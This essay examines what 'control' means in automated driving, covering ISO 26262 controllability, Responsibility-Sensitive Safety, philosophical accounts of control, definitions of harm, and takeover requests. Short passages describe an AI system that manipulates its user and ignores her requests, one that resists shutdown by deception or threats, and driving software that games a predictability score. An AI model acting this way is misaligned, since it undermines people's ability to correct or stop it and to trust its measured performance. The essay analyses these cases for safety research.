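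Exposure works in the same way. An uncontrollable and possibly fatal fault needs only level A if the situation in which it matters is very improbable (E1). Engineers assign each hazard the highest level it reaches in any situation. NHTSA's analysts assessed steer-by-wire in 14 situations and gave level D to four of the six hazards they identified. Misleading feedback through the steering wheel received level B, and extra drag from badly angled rear wheels received level A.

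These ratings depend on what the analysts assume about the driver. NHTSA's study assumed a driver who was physically capable of driving and neither impaired nor distracted. In a related paper, *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues divided drivers of Level 2 cars into those who are fully engaged in driving and those who are not, and called the difference crucial for a proper safety analysis. A steering fault that an attentive driver would easily correct may be uncontrollable for someone reading a message. If so, a system that engineers built to level B because they assumed an attentive driver should have been built to level D.

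The ratings also apply only to malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) excludes how well electronic systems perform when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function, covers cases such as a lane-keeping system that follows a faded line off the road while every component works as designed. It uses the same scheme for classifying risk.

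### Keeping faults within a driver's reach

Engineers can also determine what drivers can manage and limit the machine to that. Monkhouse gives the example of a computer-controlled engine. The accelerator pedal no longer controls the engine directly. Instead, software calculates how much torque to deliver, and an error could make the car surge. A monitoring program therefore compares the torque the driver has requested with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing.

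A typical limit is that the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. Over one second, an excess of 1.5 m/s² adds 5.4 km/h to the car's speed and carries it 0.75 metres further than the driver intended. If the excess passes the limit, the monitor restricts the engine or shuts it down. The driver handles smaller surges by easing off the pedal or braking.

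The same method suits newer technology. In an electric car with a motor in each wheel, unequal power on the two sides makes the car turn. Researchers studied how drivers responded to such disturbances and set limits on how fast the car could rotate and how hard it could be pushed sideways. Engineers used these limits to derive a maximum power difference of 30 kW per tonne, or 45 kW for a 1.5-tonne car.

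Both limits assume a driver who is already steering and watching the road. Monkhouse shows how even modest automation undermines that assumption. Lane-keeping assistance nudges a car back when it drifts. A driver who needs the nudge has probably stopped paying attention, so she is poorly prepared to take over if the system fails then. In older designs, a system that detected its own fault could usually switch itself off and let the driver carry on without it. Switching off lane-keeping assistance may remove the help just when she needs it.

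### How many drivers must succeed

Engineers often assign the controllability class by judgment, using their knowledge of a feature and their experience of how cars handle. Monkhouse considers this workable in an industry that has changed its products slowly and kept much the same steering wheel and pedals for a century. CAST, a project that followed DRIVE, provides some evidence for this approach. It simulated several vehicle hazards, and the results correlated with ratings engineers had made at their desks beforehand. But engineers' experience is a weaker guide to features that change what the driver does.

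The alternative is to test people. The code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, covers "customer clinics" alongside controllability. In these clinics, researchers watch how ordinary drivers manage when they try out a feature.

Suppose a carmaker exposes 20 randomly chosen drivers to a steering fault in a simulator and all 20 avoid a crash. The carmaker can claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of all drivers could cope with the fault. If only 85% could cope, the chance of all 20 succeeding would be 0.85 to the power of 20, or 3.9%, which is below the 5% threshold conventionally used to reject an assumption. The test is too small to support a claim of 90%, because if exactly 90% of drivers could cope, all 20 would still succeed 12% of the time.

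To support a claim that at least a share p of drivers can cope, the number of drivers n, all of them successful, must satisfy

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

The requirement rises steeply as p approaches 1, and a single failure raises it further.

| Share of drivers claimed | Drivers needed if all succeed | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A trial with 299 drivers is expensive, and it would cover only one fault in one situation. The carmaker cannot use fewer drivers by testing each one ten times, because they will expect the fault after the first run. The calculation is also valid only if the people tested resemble those who will buy the car. If volunteers for a simulator study are more alert than drivers on their way home from work, the result overstates how many people could cope, even if all 299 volunteers do. In a car that usually drives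 itself, the result also depends on how long people take to resume driving.

### States with a way out

Robotics researchers have a more abstract account of harm avoidance, which applies with or without a driver. Let x be the state of a vehicle and its surroundings, including everyone's position and speed, and let K be the set of states in which a collision is occurring. The safe states are those that leave at least one way out:

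Safe = { x : some available series of actions keeps the state outside K from now on }

Every other state is an inevitable collision state, a term that the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced in 2003. The vehicle may not have hit anything yet, but no action it can take will prevent a crash.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that blocks its lane. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs v²/2b, or 25 metres, to stop. If the car can only brake, it is in a safe state 30 metres from the lorry, but at 20 metres a collision is inevitable. If the next lane is free, the car can also swerve. Moving two metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres forward, so at 20 metres it could still swerve past the corner of the lorry. It would not have that option if there were a cyclist in the next lane.

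The boundary also depends on who has to act. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the lorry and press the brake travels 30 metres before the car begins to slow, so she needs 55 metres to stop. If the lorry is between 25 and 55 metres away, an automatic brake that responds almost at once can stop the car in time, but the driver cannot. If control means the ability to avoid harm, the human-machine team still controls the car at those distances, although the driver alone no longer does.

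The ability to avoid harm is a weaker requirement than Kalman's controllability, which is the ability to reach any state. A car with a dead engine and good brakes is not controllable in Kalman's sense, but it may still avoid a crash easily. The controllability rating in ISO 26262 is closer to the ability to avoid harm, because it estimates how many people would find one of the remaining ways to do so in time after a malfunction.

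The safe set is hard to calculate on a real road because it depends on what everybody else will do. If a planner assumes other drivers might do anything, hardly any state is safe, since a car in the next lane could always swerve into its path. If it assumes they will all carry on as they are, it will fail to allow for a driver who brakes. Any usable calculation therefore needs an assumption about how badly other people might behave.

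### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, makes those assumptions explicit. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known part is a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

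In this formula, v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until its response time is over and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

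Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The four terms are 30, 1, 128 and 56 metres, so the safe distance is about 103 metres. With a two-second response time, it is 152 metres. If the rear car is certain to brake as hard as the front car, at 8 m/s², the safe distance with a one-second response time is only 39 metres.

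The result therefore depends as much on the assumed values as on the formula. Cautious values make the car leave gaps that other drivers keep moving into, while bold values make it unsafe on a wet road. A later standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), sets out the assumptions that such models use about other road users' foreseeable behaviour.

RSS adds rules for sideways movement, right of way and places where the view is blocked. When the distance to another vehicle becomes unsafe, the car must respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking at b_min or harder. Its designers proved that if all road users follow the rules, and the assumed limits hold, there will be no collisions. They also intended the rules to determine who is to blame for a collision. For example, a car that is hit from behind while stopped at a red light has broken no rule and is not at fault.

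RSS therefore differs from the set of safe states in two ways. A car that follows too closely has broken the rule, but it is not in an inevitable collision state unless the car in front brakes hard. A car can also obey every rule and still be in a crash that somebody else causes, although one rule requires it to avoid such a crash if it can do so without causing another. The guarantee for a single car is only that it will not be to blame, which is weaker than a guarantee that nobody will be hurt. Like the measure of influence that George and colleagues built on expected moves, RSS contains a disputable norm about how people ought to drive.

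### When there is no driver to credit

In a car without a driver, there may be nobody inside who can react to a malfunction, because the passengers may be blind or may never have learned to drive. Schildbach concludes that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 for cars at Level 3 and above, and that their systems will mostly need high integrity levels. Switching off a faulty system is no longer a safe response, because there may be nobody to take over. The automation has to keep working until the car has stopped somewhere safe.

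The effect extends to parts unrelated to automation. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, consider a company that fits a self-driving system to an existing model of car. The carmaker's engineers had designed its brakes, lights and engine assuming that a competent driver would deal with certain failures, and had therefore accepted lower integrity levels. Without a driver, the automation must deal with those failures, even if its designers were not told about them.

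Some of the duties are easy to overlook. Koopman and his co-authors, who had experienced a few of these failures themselves, list drivers who:

- press much harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails,
- hold the car steady after a tyre bursts,
- pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system stops working on a slippery road,
- find their way to a stop by starlight after the headlights go out at speed.

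If the carmaker does not share its safety analysis, the company may be unable to learn all the assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black advise it to obtain or reconstruct them, and then to show that the automation can do what the driver was supposed to do. If the assumptions are unavailable, its engineers should analyse how each relevant part of the vehicle could fail. They should also treat every defect reported in comparable cars as possible, including unintended acceleration and sensors that indicate the opposite of the car's true direction of travel.

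Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, describe a problem for makers of ordinary components, which contribute nothing to automated driving and fail in the same ways whether or not a car has a driver. If there is no driver to avoid harm, analysts must either assume that every hazardous event is uncontrollable, which raises the cost of the part, or rate the risk by some other method and depart from the standard. Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability that covers cars with and without drivers and introduces no new risks.

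These two concerns are compatible. A brake component built to level B may be good enough for a driverless car if the automation can handle the component's failures as well as a driver did. Koopman and his co-authors ask for evidence of that ability, and Shah and Ibarra ask for a definition under which it could count. The current definition counts only people's reactions and the external measures that support them. Even some recent guidance covers only cars with drivers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems*, which engineers can use to test for a minimum level of controllability, applies only to manual driving and excludes automated steering and hands-free misuse.

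### Transferability and predictability

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) proposes two measures to serve the role of controllability in driverless cars. Several of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. The measures are not part of ISO 26262; the researchers offer them as extra evidence and leave the standard's method of assigning integrity levels unchanged.

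*Transferability* is a vehicle's ability to pass safely from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault becomes dangerous. It has four classes. At T0, a fully redundant system takes over without interruption. At T1, the vehicle loses some function but can usually reach a safe place such as the hard shoulder. At T2, success depends on the circumstances, and the vehicle may only be able to stop in its lane. At T3, the vehicle has no fallback that works in the situation.

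The class a maker designs for may differ from the class the vehicle achieves on a given road. Suppose engineers design a truck to pull onto the shoulder (T1) after a sensor fault. Where roadworks close the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane (T2). Shinde and colleagues call this a gap of one class. The maker must qualify its claim, do more testing or keep the truck off such roads. A gap of two or more classes invalidates the claim for those conditions unless the maker changes the design or the operating conditions.

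The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the fallback's success rate, so the same arithmetic applies to testing machines as to testing drivers. If a fallback works in 20 trials out of 20, that lower end is still only about 85%. But engineers can inject the same fault into a test vehicle hundreds of times, whereas a driver would learn to expect it.

*Predictability* is the extent to which other road users can tell what the vehicle is about to do before they must commit to a response. To assess it, Shinde and colleagues ask whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in the circumstances, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals agree with its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves without visible cause. The worst of the four results sets the class, from P0 to P3.

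They measure clarity of intention with entropy, the same quantity that Douer and Meyer use to measure a person's share of influence:

clarity = 1 − H(g) / log |G|

G is the list of things the vehicle might do next, |G| is their number, and H(g) is the observer's uncertainty about which one it will do. If a pedestrian thinks a car is equally likely to stop or drive on, clarity is 0. If she is 90% sure it will stop, clarity is 0.53. Timing also matters. If she must decide within three seconds whether to step out, and needs one second to respond, the car has to show what it will do within two seconds.

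The two classes combine into a single rating on the scale from C0 to C3:

C_u = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A truck that can usually reach the shoulder (T1) and moves as people expect (P0) scores 1. If other road users cannot make sense of its movements (P3), it scores 3, the same as a truck with no fallback.

Shinde and colleagues offer this rule as an illustration and discuss others, such as taking the worse of the two classes. A fully redundant vehicle whose movements nobody can predict (T0 and P3) scores 2 under the penalty rule but 3 under the worse-class rule. The researchers give transferability more weight because engineers can measure it in controlled tests, whereas predictability depends on who is watching. That is a reason to trust the transferability measurement more, but it does not show that unpredictable movement is less dangerous.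 The thresholds for each class still need calibration, and the combined score needs to be compared with data on hazardous events.

The proposal is closer to ISO 26262 than it seems. Shinde and colleagues quote the standard as defining controllability by the reactions of "the driver", but its actual wording is "the persons involved". That definition already includes pedestrians and other drivers, and predictability measures something that helps them react in time. Transferability is the larger change, because it means the machine's ability to avoid harm counts toward controllability, whereas only people's ability counts under the standard.

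That credit creates a risk of counting the same safeguard twice. Under Shinde and colleagues' rules, engineers who lower a hazard's rating because the truck has a backup computer cannot also use that computer to meet the resulting integrity level, unless it was part of the system they set out to rate. They also forbid a similar shortcut in training. A company may reward its driving software for scoring well on predictability, but it then needs an independent monitor to assess the vehicle's behavior, because the software may have learned to raise the score without making the vehicle any easier for a pedestrian to predict.

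## Where the two definitions disagree

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h with a person at the wheel. When a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead, an alert sounds and she has to avoid it herself. The lanes on either side are full, so she can only brake, which slows the car at 8 m/s². The car needs 58 metres to stop from 110 km/h (about 30.6 m/s). She therefore has to start braking within the first 92 metres, which the car covers in 3.0 seconds.

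Suppose she brakes after 2.7 seconds. The car has travelled about 83 metres by then and stops after about 141, with 9 metres to spare. A driver who takes 4 seconds has used up 122 metres. If v is the speed, b the braking rate, D the distance at the alert and t the delay, her car hits the stopped vehicle at

v_impact = √(v² − 2b(D − vt))

This comes to 22 metres per second, or about 80 km/h. If she had never braked, the car would have hit the vehicle at 110 km/h, 4.9 seconds after the alert.

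The late driver's braking reduced the impact speed by 30 km/h and removed almost half of the car's kinetic energy. She had some control of the car if control is defined as influence, but none if it is defined as harm avoidance and the harm is a crash, because she reacted too late to prevent one.

Influence and harm avoidance can combine in four ways:

| | Could avoid the crash | Could not avoid the crash |
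|---|---|---|
| Changed what the car did | Driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds | Driver who brakes after 4 seconds |
| Did not change what the car did | Driving instructor who leaves her pedals alone | Driver who needs 5 seconds and has not braked when the car hits |

In everyday speech, being in control can mean being able to prevent harm. A driving instructor has an extra set of pedals on the passenger's side. In a good lesson she never presses them, and the car goes where the learner takes it, but *Dual control cars*, a guide from the driving school PassMeFast, still describes her as staying "in control of the vehicle at all times".

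The two definitions disagree about the instructor only if influence means what somebody actually does. On a measure of ability such as empowerment, the instructor scores well. The late driver also scores well, because pressing her brake pedal always slows the car. She has influence in both senses, but the car still crashes.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) supports the harm-avoidance definition in such cases. In one example, a person "never was in control" because a badly designed system gave her too little time and awareness of the situation to intervene.

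That verdict depends on what "could" means. The late driver had three seconds in which braking would have been enough, and her foot and the brakes worked. If she was reading a message, many people would say she could have stopped and failed to. But if most attentive drivers need four seconds, the same people would say she couldn't have stopped, and would blame whoever set the alert at 150 metres. Anyone who defines control as harm avoidance has to decide which facts about the driver to hold fixed. Trials can show what share of drivers would stop in time, but not whether this driver could have.

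### Guidance control and regulative control

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who controls what she does must have been able to do otherwise. John Martin Fischer, who developed much of his view with Mark Ravizza, thinks "control" covers two different things. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) explains them with two cars.

A driver turns right in a car that works normally. He has *guidance control* because he guides the car to the right, and *regulative control* because he could have guided it to the left instead. A second car has a steering fault he doesn't know about. It responds normally when he steers right, but if he tried to steer anywhere else, it would veer right along exactly the same path. He steers right, so the fault plays no part. He has guidance control of this car without regulative control or, as Fischer puts it, he controls the car but does not have control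 over its movements.

Guidance control requires more than causing the turn. A driver who sneezes and jerks the wheel to the right causes the car to turn but does not guide it. Fischer requires that the process behind the action respond to reasons. To test this, he imagines the same process operating when the driver has good reasons to do something else. In a suitable range of such cases, the driver must recognise the reasons and act on them. The process must also be the driver's own, which excludes someone whose choices come from secret electrical stimulation of his brain.

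Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. He borrows a case from John Locke, in which a man decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The man stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. A critic can reply that the man still had alternatives, since he could have tried the door, just as the driver could have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt designed a case to remove even those alternatives. An onlooker stands ready to interfere with a person's brain at the first sign that she will choose differently, but she never shows one. Some critics still find an alternative in such a case, but Fischer calls it a mere "flicker of freedom", too slight to explain why anybody is responsible.

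Neither kind of control matches either definition exactly. In the car with the faulty steering, the driver's empowerment over its direction is 0 bits, because the car goes right whatever he does. His ResQu share, the measure of a person's contribution based on uncertainty, would be undefined (zero divided by zero), because the outcome is never in doubt. He still has guidance control, because the turn comes from his own judgment in the ordinary way, but neither measure reflects this. A person who reverses a machine's decisions at random can have a high ResQu share but no guidance control, because her reversals do not respond to reasons.

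Regulative control is broader than harm avoidance. In the 3:AM interview *Deep control, death and co*, Fischer describes it as guidance control along two paths, the one the agent takes and the one she could have taken. The late driver has regulative control over how fast her car hits the stopped vehicle, since she could have braked less. But if four seconds is the best she can do, she has no such control over whether it hits. To avoid harm, she needs an alternative in which nobody gets hurt, and controlling the crash speed does not give her one.

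A driving instructor can limit a learner in the same way as the faulty steering. Suppose a learner chooses to turn right, and the instructor would have reached across and steered right if the learner had tried anything else. The learner has only guidance control. The instructor has regulative control because she can make the car go either way, even though she never intervenes. An automated system that would override a driver but never needs to is in the same position as the instructor.

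In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer extends his account to people who do nothing. Someone is responsible for an omission if she has guidance control of it. An instructor who watches the learner approach a junction, judges that she will stop, and keeps her feet still has guidance control of her inaction. An instructor who has fallen asleep does not, even though the car moves in the same way. The sleeping instructor also could not have prevented a crash, so harm avoidance distinguishes the two instructors as well, though a record of who moved which pedal would not. Philosophers later adapted guidance control to automated systems through two conditions called tracking and tracing.

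### Objections to control as influence

A driver can score high for influence and still not have enough of it to prevent a crash. If the car on the motorway sounds its alert 150 metres from the stopped vehicle, a driver who brakes 2.7 seconds later stops in time, but if the alert comes at 100 metres, she crashes at about 92 km/h. In both cases she alone decides whether the brakes come on, so a ResQu share calculated for braking would be the same. A regulator who looked only at that figure would see no reason to prefer the earlier alert.

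The score also doesn't measure whether the influence helped. The careful supervisor and the saboteur each reversed a tenth of a machine's decisions, and they had the same ResQu share.

One reply is to measure how much the driver affects whether the car crashes, rather than how much she affects the brakes. In the motorway case, a driver who always needs four seconds has no effect on whether the car crashes, which agrees with the harm-avoidance definition. This measure tests whether her influence is enough, but not whether it is helpful, since a saboteur affects whether a car crashes as strongly as a good driver does. To tell them apart, the researcher has to say which outcome is better, and the measure then includes the main idea of control as harm avoidance.

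Another reply is that the influence definition is right to credit the late driver with some control. A crash at 80 km/h has about half the energy of one at 110, and designers of brakes, barriers or seat belts need to know that she made this difference. A definition that treated her the same as the driver who never braked would lose this information. A supporter of the harm-avoidance definition can keep it by counting degrees of harm. ISO 26262 already defines controllability in terms of a "specified" harm, so an analyst could find that the late driver cannot avoid a collision but can avoid some of the injuries. This brings the definitions closer together but makes it less clear whether she was in control.

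### Objections to control as harm avoidance

If control meant only the ability to avoid harm, the owner of a car that never leaves the garage would have almost perfect control of it, and a carmaker could improve any car's control score by making it stop at every shadow.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous. In the motorway example the stopped vehicle is the hazard, and an airliner at 35,000 feet cannot stop safely. But these cases do not answer the objection, because many vehicles are safest when parked. A better answer treats harm avoidance as a constraint on achieving some other aim. The designer first requires the car to complete the journey in a reasonable time, then compares cars by how well the people and machines in them can prevent injuries on the way. A supporter who gives this answer has accepted that the ability to avoid harm is only part of control.

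The same is true of goals unrelated to safety. Suppose a passenger asks her car to take her to the airport and it drives her to a shopping centre instead. Nobody is hurt, and the car could have avoided any harm along the way. Most people would say that she had no control over where it went. They would be right under Dennett's and Flemisch's definitions, because the car did not end up where she wanted. One could call the missed flight a harm, but if every frustrated wish counts as a harm, "harm avoidance" just means getting what one wants.

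Safety engineers can fairly answer that they never meant to define control in general. They need to know whether a fault will injure someone, and a driver's choice of destination doesn't affect that. But the objection does apply to anyone who uses their definition outside engineering to judge whether people are in charge of their machines.

A team can also avoid harm very well while its human member can do nothing. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may have no brake, no steering wheel and no idea what is about to happen. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect control. *Direct control* concerns how far the system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override its decisions. *Indirect control* concerns how far people can trust the system to perform well. If the taxi performs well, its passenger has indirect control but no direct control.

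The simplest reply is to specify whether the ability belongs to the team or to the person, since an automatic brake can let the team stop a car when the driver no longer can. A supporter of harm avoidance might also deny that the passenger lacks anything important, because she arrives unhurt, while the driver who brakes too late crashes despite having a working pedal. That argument is more persuasive if human control matters only because it prevents injuries than if it also matters because people should have a say in what machines do with them.

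### What counts as harm

Defining control as harm avoidance also requires a definition of harm. Harm can't mean being worse off than before, since a car may injure someone to save her life. The alternative, being worse off than she would otherwise have been, also has problems. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack plainly harmed him, but it left him no worse off because he would have died anyway.

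Their own definition gives each outcome a utility between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best) and adds a *default utility*, a baseline against which to judge what happened. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The utility of the outcome is below the default.
- There is an alternative action such that doing this one, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

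Beckers and his co-authors test for causation by replacing the action with the alternative while holding chosen facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, they hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack, he then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. An action *strictly* harms someone if, in addition, the alternative would have left her at least as well off with nothing held fixed.

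Their main example is close to the motorway case. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its maker's rule is to give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so with only 8 seconds left, the car does not alert him. Instead, it steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Bob says that the car harmed him, and that he could have swerved around the stationary car if he had been alerted.

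Let no injury have a utility of 1, the fence 0.5 and the collision 0. If the default is 1, Bob fell below it. To find out whether the steering caused this, take the steering away and hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the obstacle. Bob is then uninjured, so the car harmed him. Whether it strictly harmed him depends on the alternatives:

| Default utility | Alternative to the fence | Result |
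|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | Harm, but not strict harm, because Bob would have been worse off |
| 1 | Alert Bob, who then escapes | Strict harm |
| 0.5 | Either | No harm, because Bob is not below the default |

The manufacturer can accept the result in the top row and argue that the car was justified. Bob can insist on the middle row. Someone who thinks a driver in such an emergency is entitled to expect no more than a minor injury would set the default at 0.5. The definition shows exactly where the parties differ but does not settle the dispute, and Beckers and colleagues do not intend it to. They regard the adjustable default as an advantage because expectations vary. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one.

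In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson argue that this definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They compare what the agent did with a default action instead of a default level of utility. In Bob's case, steering into the fence did him no harm if the default action is to do nothing, but it harmed him if the default is to alert him and he is right about his driving.

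Beckers and his co-authors object that measuring harm against a default action can hide real harm. For example, a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. By this measure the doctor did no harm, because she took the default action, although the medicine clearly harmed the patient. The two accounts are similar for strict harm. Richens and colleagues say that Beckers's definition there amounts to taking the largest harm over all possible default actions and then applying a cut-off. Both accounts need a baseline that causal analysis alone cannot supply, much as feasible action-space reduction needs an expected move.

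Bob's case raises another problem for defining control through harm. Whether the car strictly harmed him depends on whether he could have escaped if it had alerted him, and so on how much control he would have had. The reasoning need not be circular, because researchers could use a simulator to measure how many drivers escape with less than 8 seconds' warning. But someone must first decide that alerting the driver counts as an alternative. In most road crashes the baseline is obvious, because the people involved were uninjured beforehand and could expect to stay so. The definition of harm becomes contentious when every available action hurts someone, or when a machine chooses a small injury to prevent a large one.

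### When obeying a person protects her

Influence and harm avoidance can come apart, but under some conditions one guarantees a form of the other. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a result of this kind for AI systems that a person can tell to shut down. In their model, the system acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the system responds. U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. H = 0 means that she requests a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system shuts down. They set three conditions:

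- *Obedience*: if she requests a shutdown, the system always shuts down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever would normally have led to it.
- *Vigilance*: she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would do better on average with one than without one. The system must ensure that she is vigilant, so it cannot deceive her, threaten her or withhold information to avoid being switched off.
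- *Caution*: shutting down would leave her no worse than neutral on average, or E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

If all three conditions hold, her expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides the situations she might observe into two groups. Where shutting down is better for her, vigilance means she asks for it and obedience means she gets it, so she does as well as she would under shutdown. In the other situations, what the system does is at least as good for her on average as shutting down. Overall, then, she does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least 0.

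Suppose a car has a stop button, and stopping is always worth 0 to the driver. Driving on is worth 1 on nine trips in ten and −20 on the tenth, when there is a hazard ahead. If she never presses the button, her average is −1.1. If she presses it for every hazard and the car obeys, her average is 0.9. If she misses a fifth of the hazards, it drops to 0.5, which is still positive. But if driving into a hazard is worth −100 instead of −20, missing a fifth of them lowers her average to −1.1. Carey and Everitt prove more generally that if a system ever disobeys, or the person's vigilance ever lapses, there is some set of preferences under which the person ends up worse off than if the system had shut down.

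The conditions help explain what went wrong for the late driver. She had influence over her car, and it was obedient, since it braked as soon as she pressed the pedal. But she was not vigilant, because braking was better for her than driving on as soon as the alert sounded, and she did not brake for four seconds. Carey and Everitt treat shutdown instructability, their name for the three conditions together, as a joint property of a system and a particular person, so a car could have it with an alert driver but not with a tired one.

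They also call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that is better for the person, whatever she asks. Together with caution, this too guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests, yet still shuts down whenever she would be better off if it did. If her preferences change so that she simply wants the chatbot to obey her, its behavior no longer serves her. An obedient system adapts to such a change as long as she stays vigilant. This is a reason to value a passenger's stop button even in a taxi that already stops whenever it should.

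The guarantee concerns an average, so it permits a serious injury if enough good trips outweigh it in the person's own utility. It also covers only the person who gives the instructions. Bystanders count only to the extent that she cares about them, so a driver who is indifferent to cyclists can be fully vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense while her obedient car endangers every cyclist it passes. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that users may make harmful requests, so designers must sometimes limit users' control.

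The system may still influence her in other ways, such as by changing her mood or preferences, provided that it does enough good to make up for it. The model allows only one kind of instruction, a yes-or-no request to shut down, though Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment of a longer interaction as a new shutdown problem. A driver cannot tell the car to move left. Shutting down must also be safe. Carey and Everitt note that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and so could switching off an autopilot in a steep turn.

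Vigilance may be the hardest condition to meet in a car. Carey and Everitt note that their guarantee requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. A driver whose car has handled the last two hours without trouble has to notice, in time, the one moment when she should step in.

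## Handing control back to a human

A driver who supervises her car's automation has to notice for herself when to take over. At SAE Level 3, the car is supposed to issue a takeover request when it reaches its limits. Researchers use the term *time budget* for the time between that request and the moment the automation can no longer handle the situation.

The driver can influence the car again as soon as she turns the wheel or presses the brake. It takes her longer to regain the ability to keep people from being hurt, because she and the car must first complete a series of steps within the time budget.

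### From the alert to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message on her phone. Further on, roadworks have covered the lane markings that the car steers by.

The car has to detect that it is approaching its limit, but it may miss the problem or hide it by correcting for it. For example, a car that steers against a leaking tyre could stay in the middle of its lane until the tyre gave way. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial plants that also draws on the cockpit, Bainbridge (1983) noted that automatic control can compensate for a fault until it is too large to correct, so the operator sees no warning trend. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that are obvious to the operator.

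The car then has to get the driver's attention, and a light on the dashboard may not reach someone who is looking at a phone. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. In the few that compared types of alert, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual signal.

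Drivers can also be wrong about whether the automation is on. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a 2023 study of groups riding in a Tesla, describes a driver who thought Autopilot, the car's partial automation, was already on when the experimenter asked them to switch it back on. The study cites earlier research that attributes such confusion partly to weak audible warnings.

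Once the driver looks up, she has to work out how fast the car is going, where the lane leads and whether anyone is beside her. Somebody who had been driving would already know most of this. Bainbridge observed that plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She wrote that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimal information.

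The driver must also decide whether to brake, steer or do both. Other traffic adds about half a second to the takeover, according to Zhang and colleagues, probably because drivers check their surroundings first. The driver then has to put down the phone and move her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than noticing and processing the alert.

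Finally, the driver has to steady the car. Drivers use their eyes to guide their hands when they steer, and this coordination lapses while a machine steers. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study published in 2026, cites an earlier experiment in which drivers avoided an obstacle. Those who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further to the side and came closer to a collision than those who had been driving manually.

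### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate human operators still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with less practice, because the machine has taken over the easy ones.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard to act and when. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot the target in both directions. An expert who has spent years only watching may be a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

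Operators' knowledge fades too, because they learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep her visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when little happens there. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

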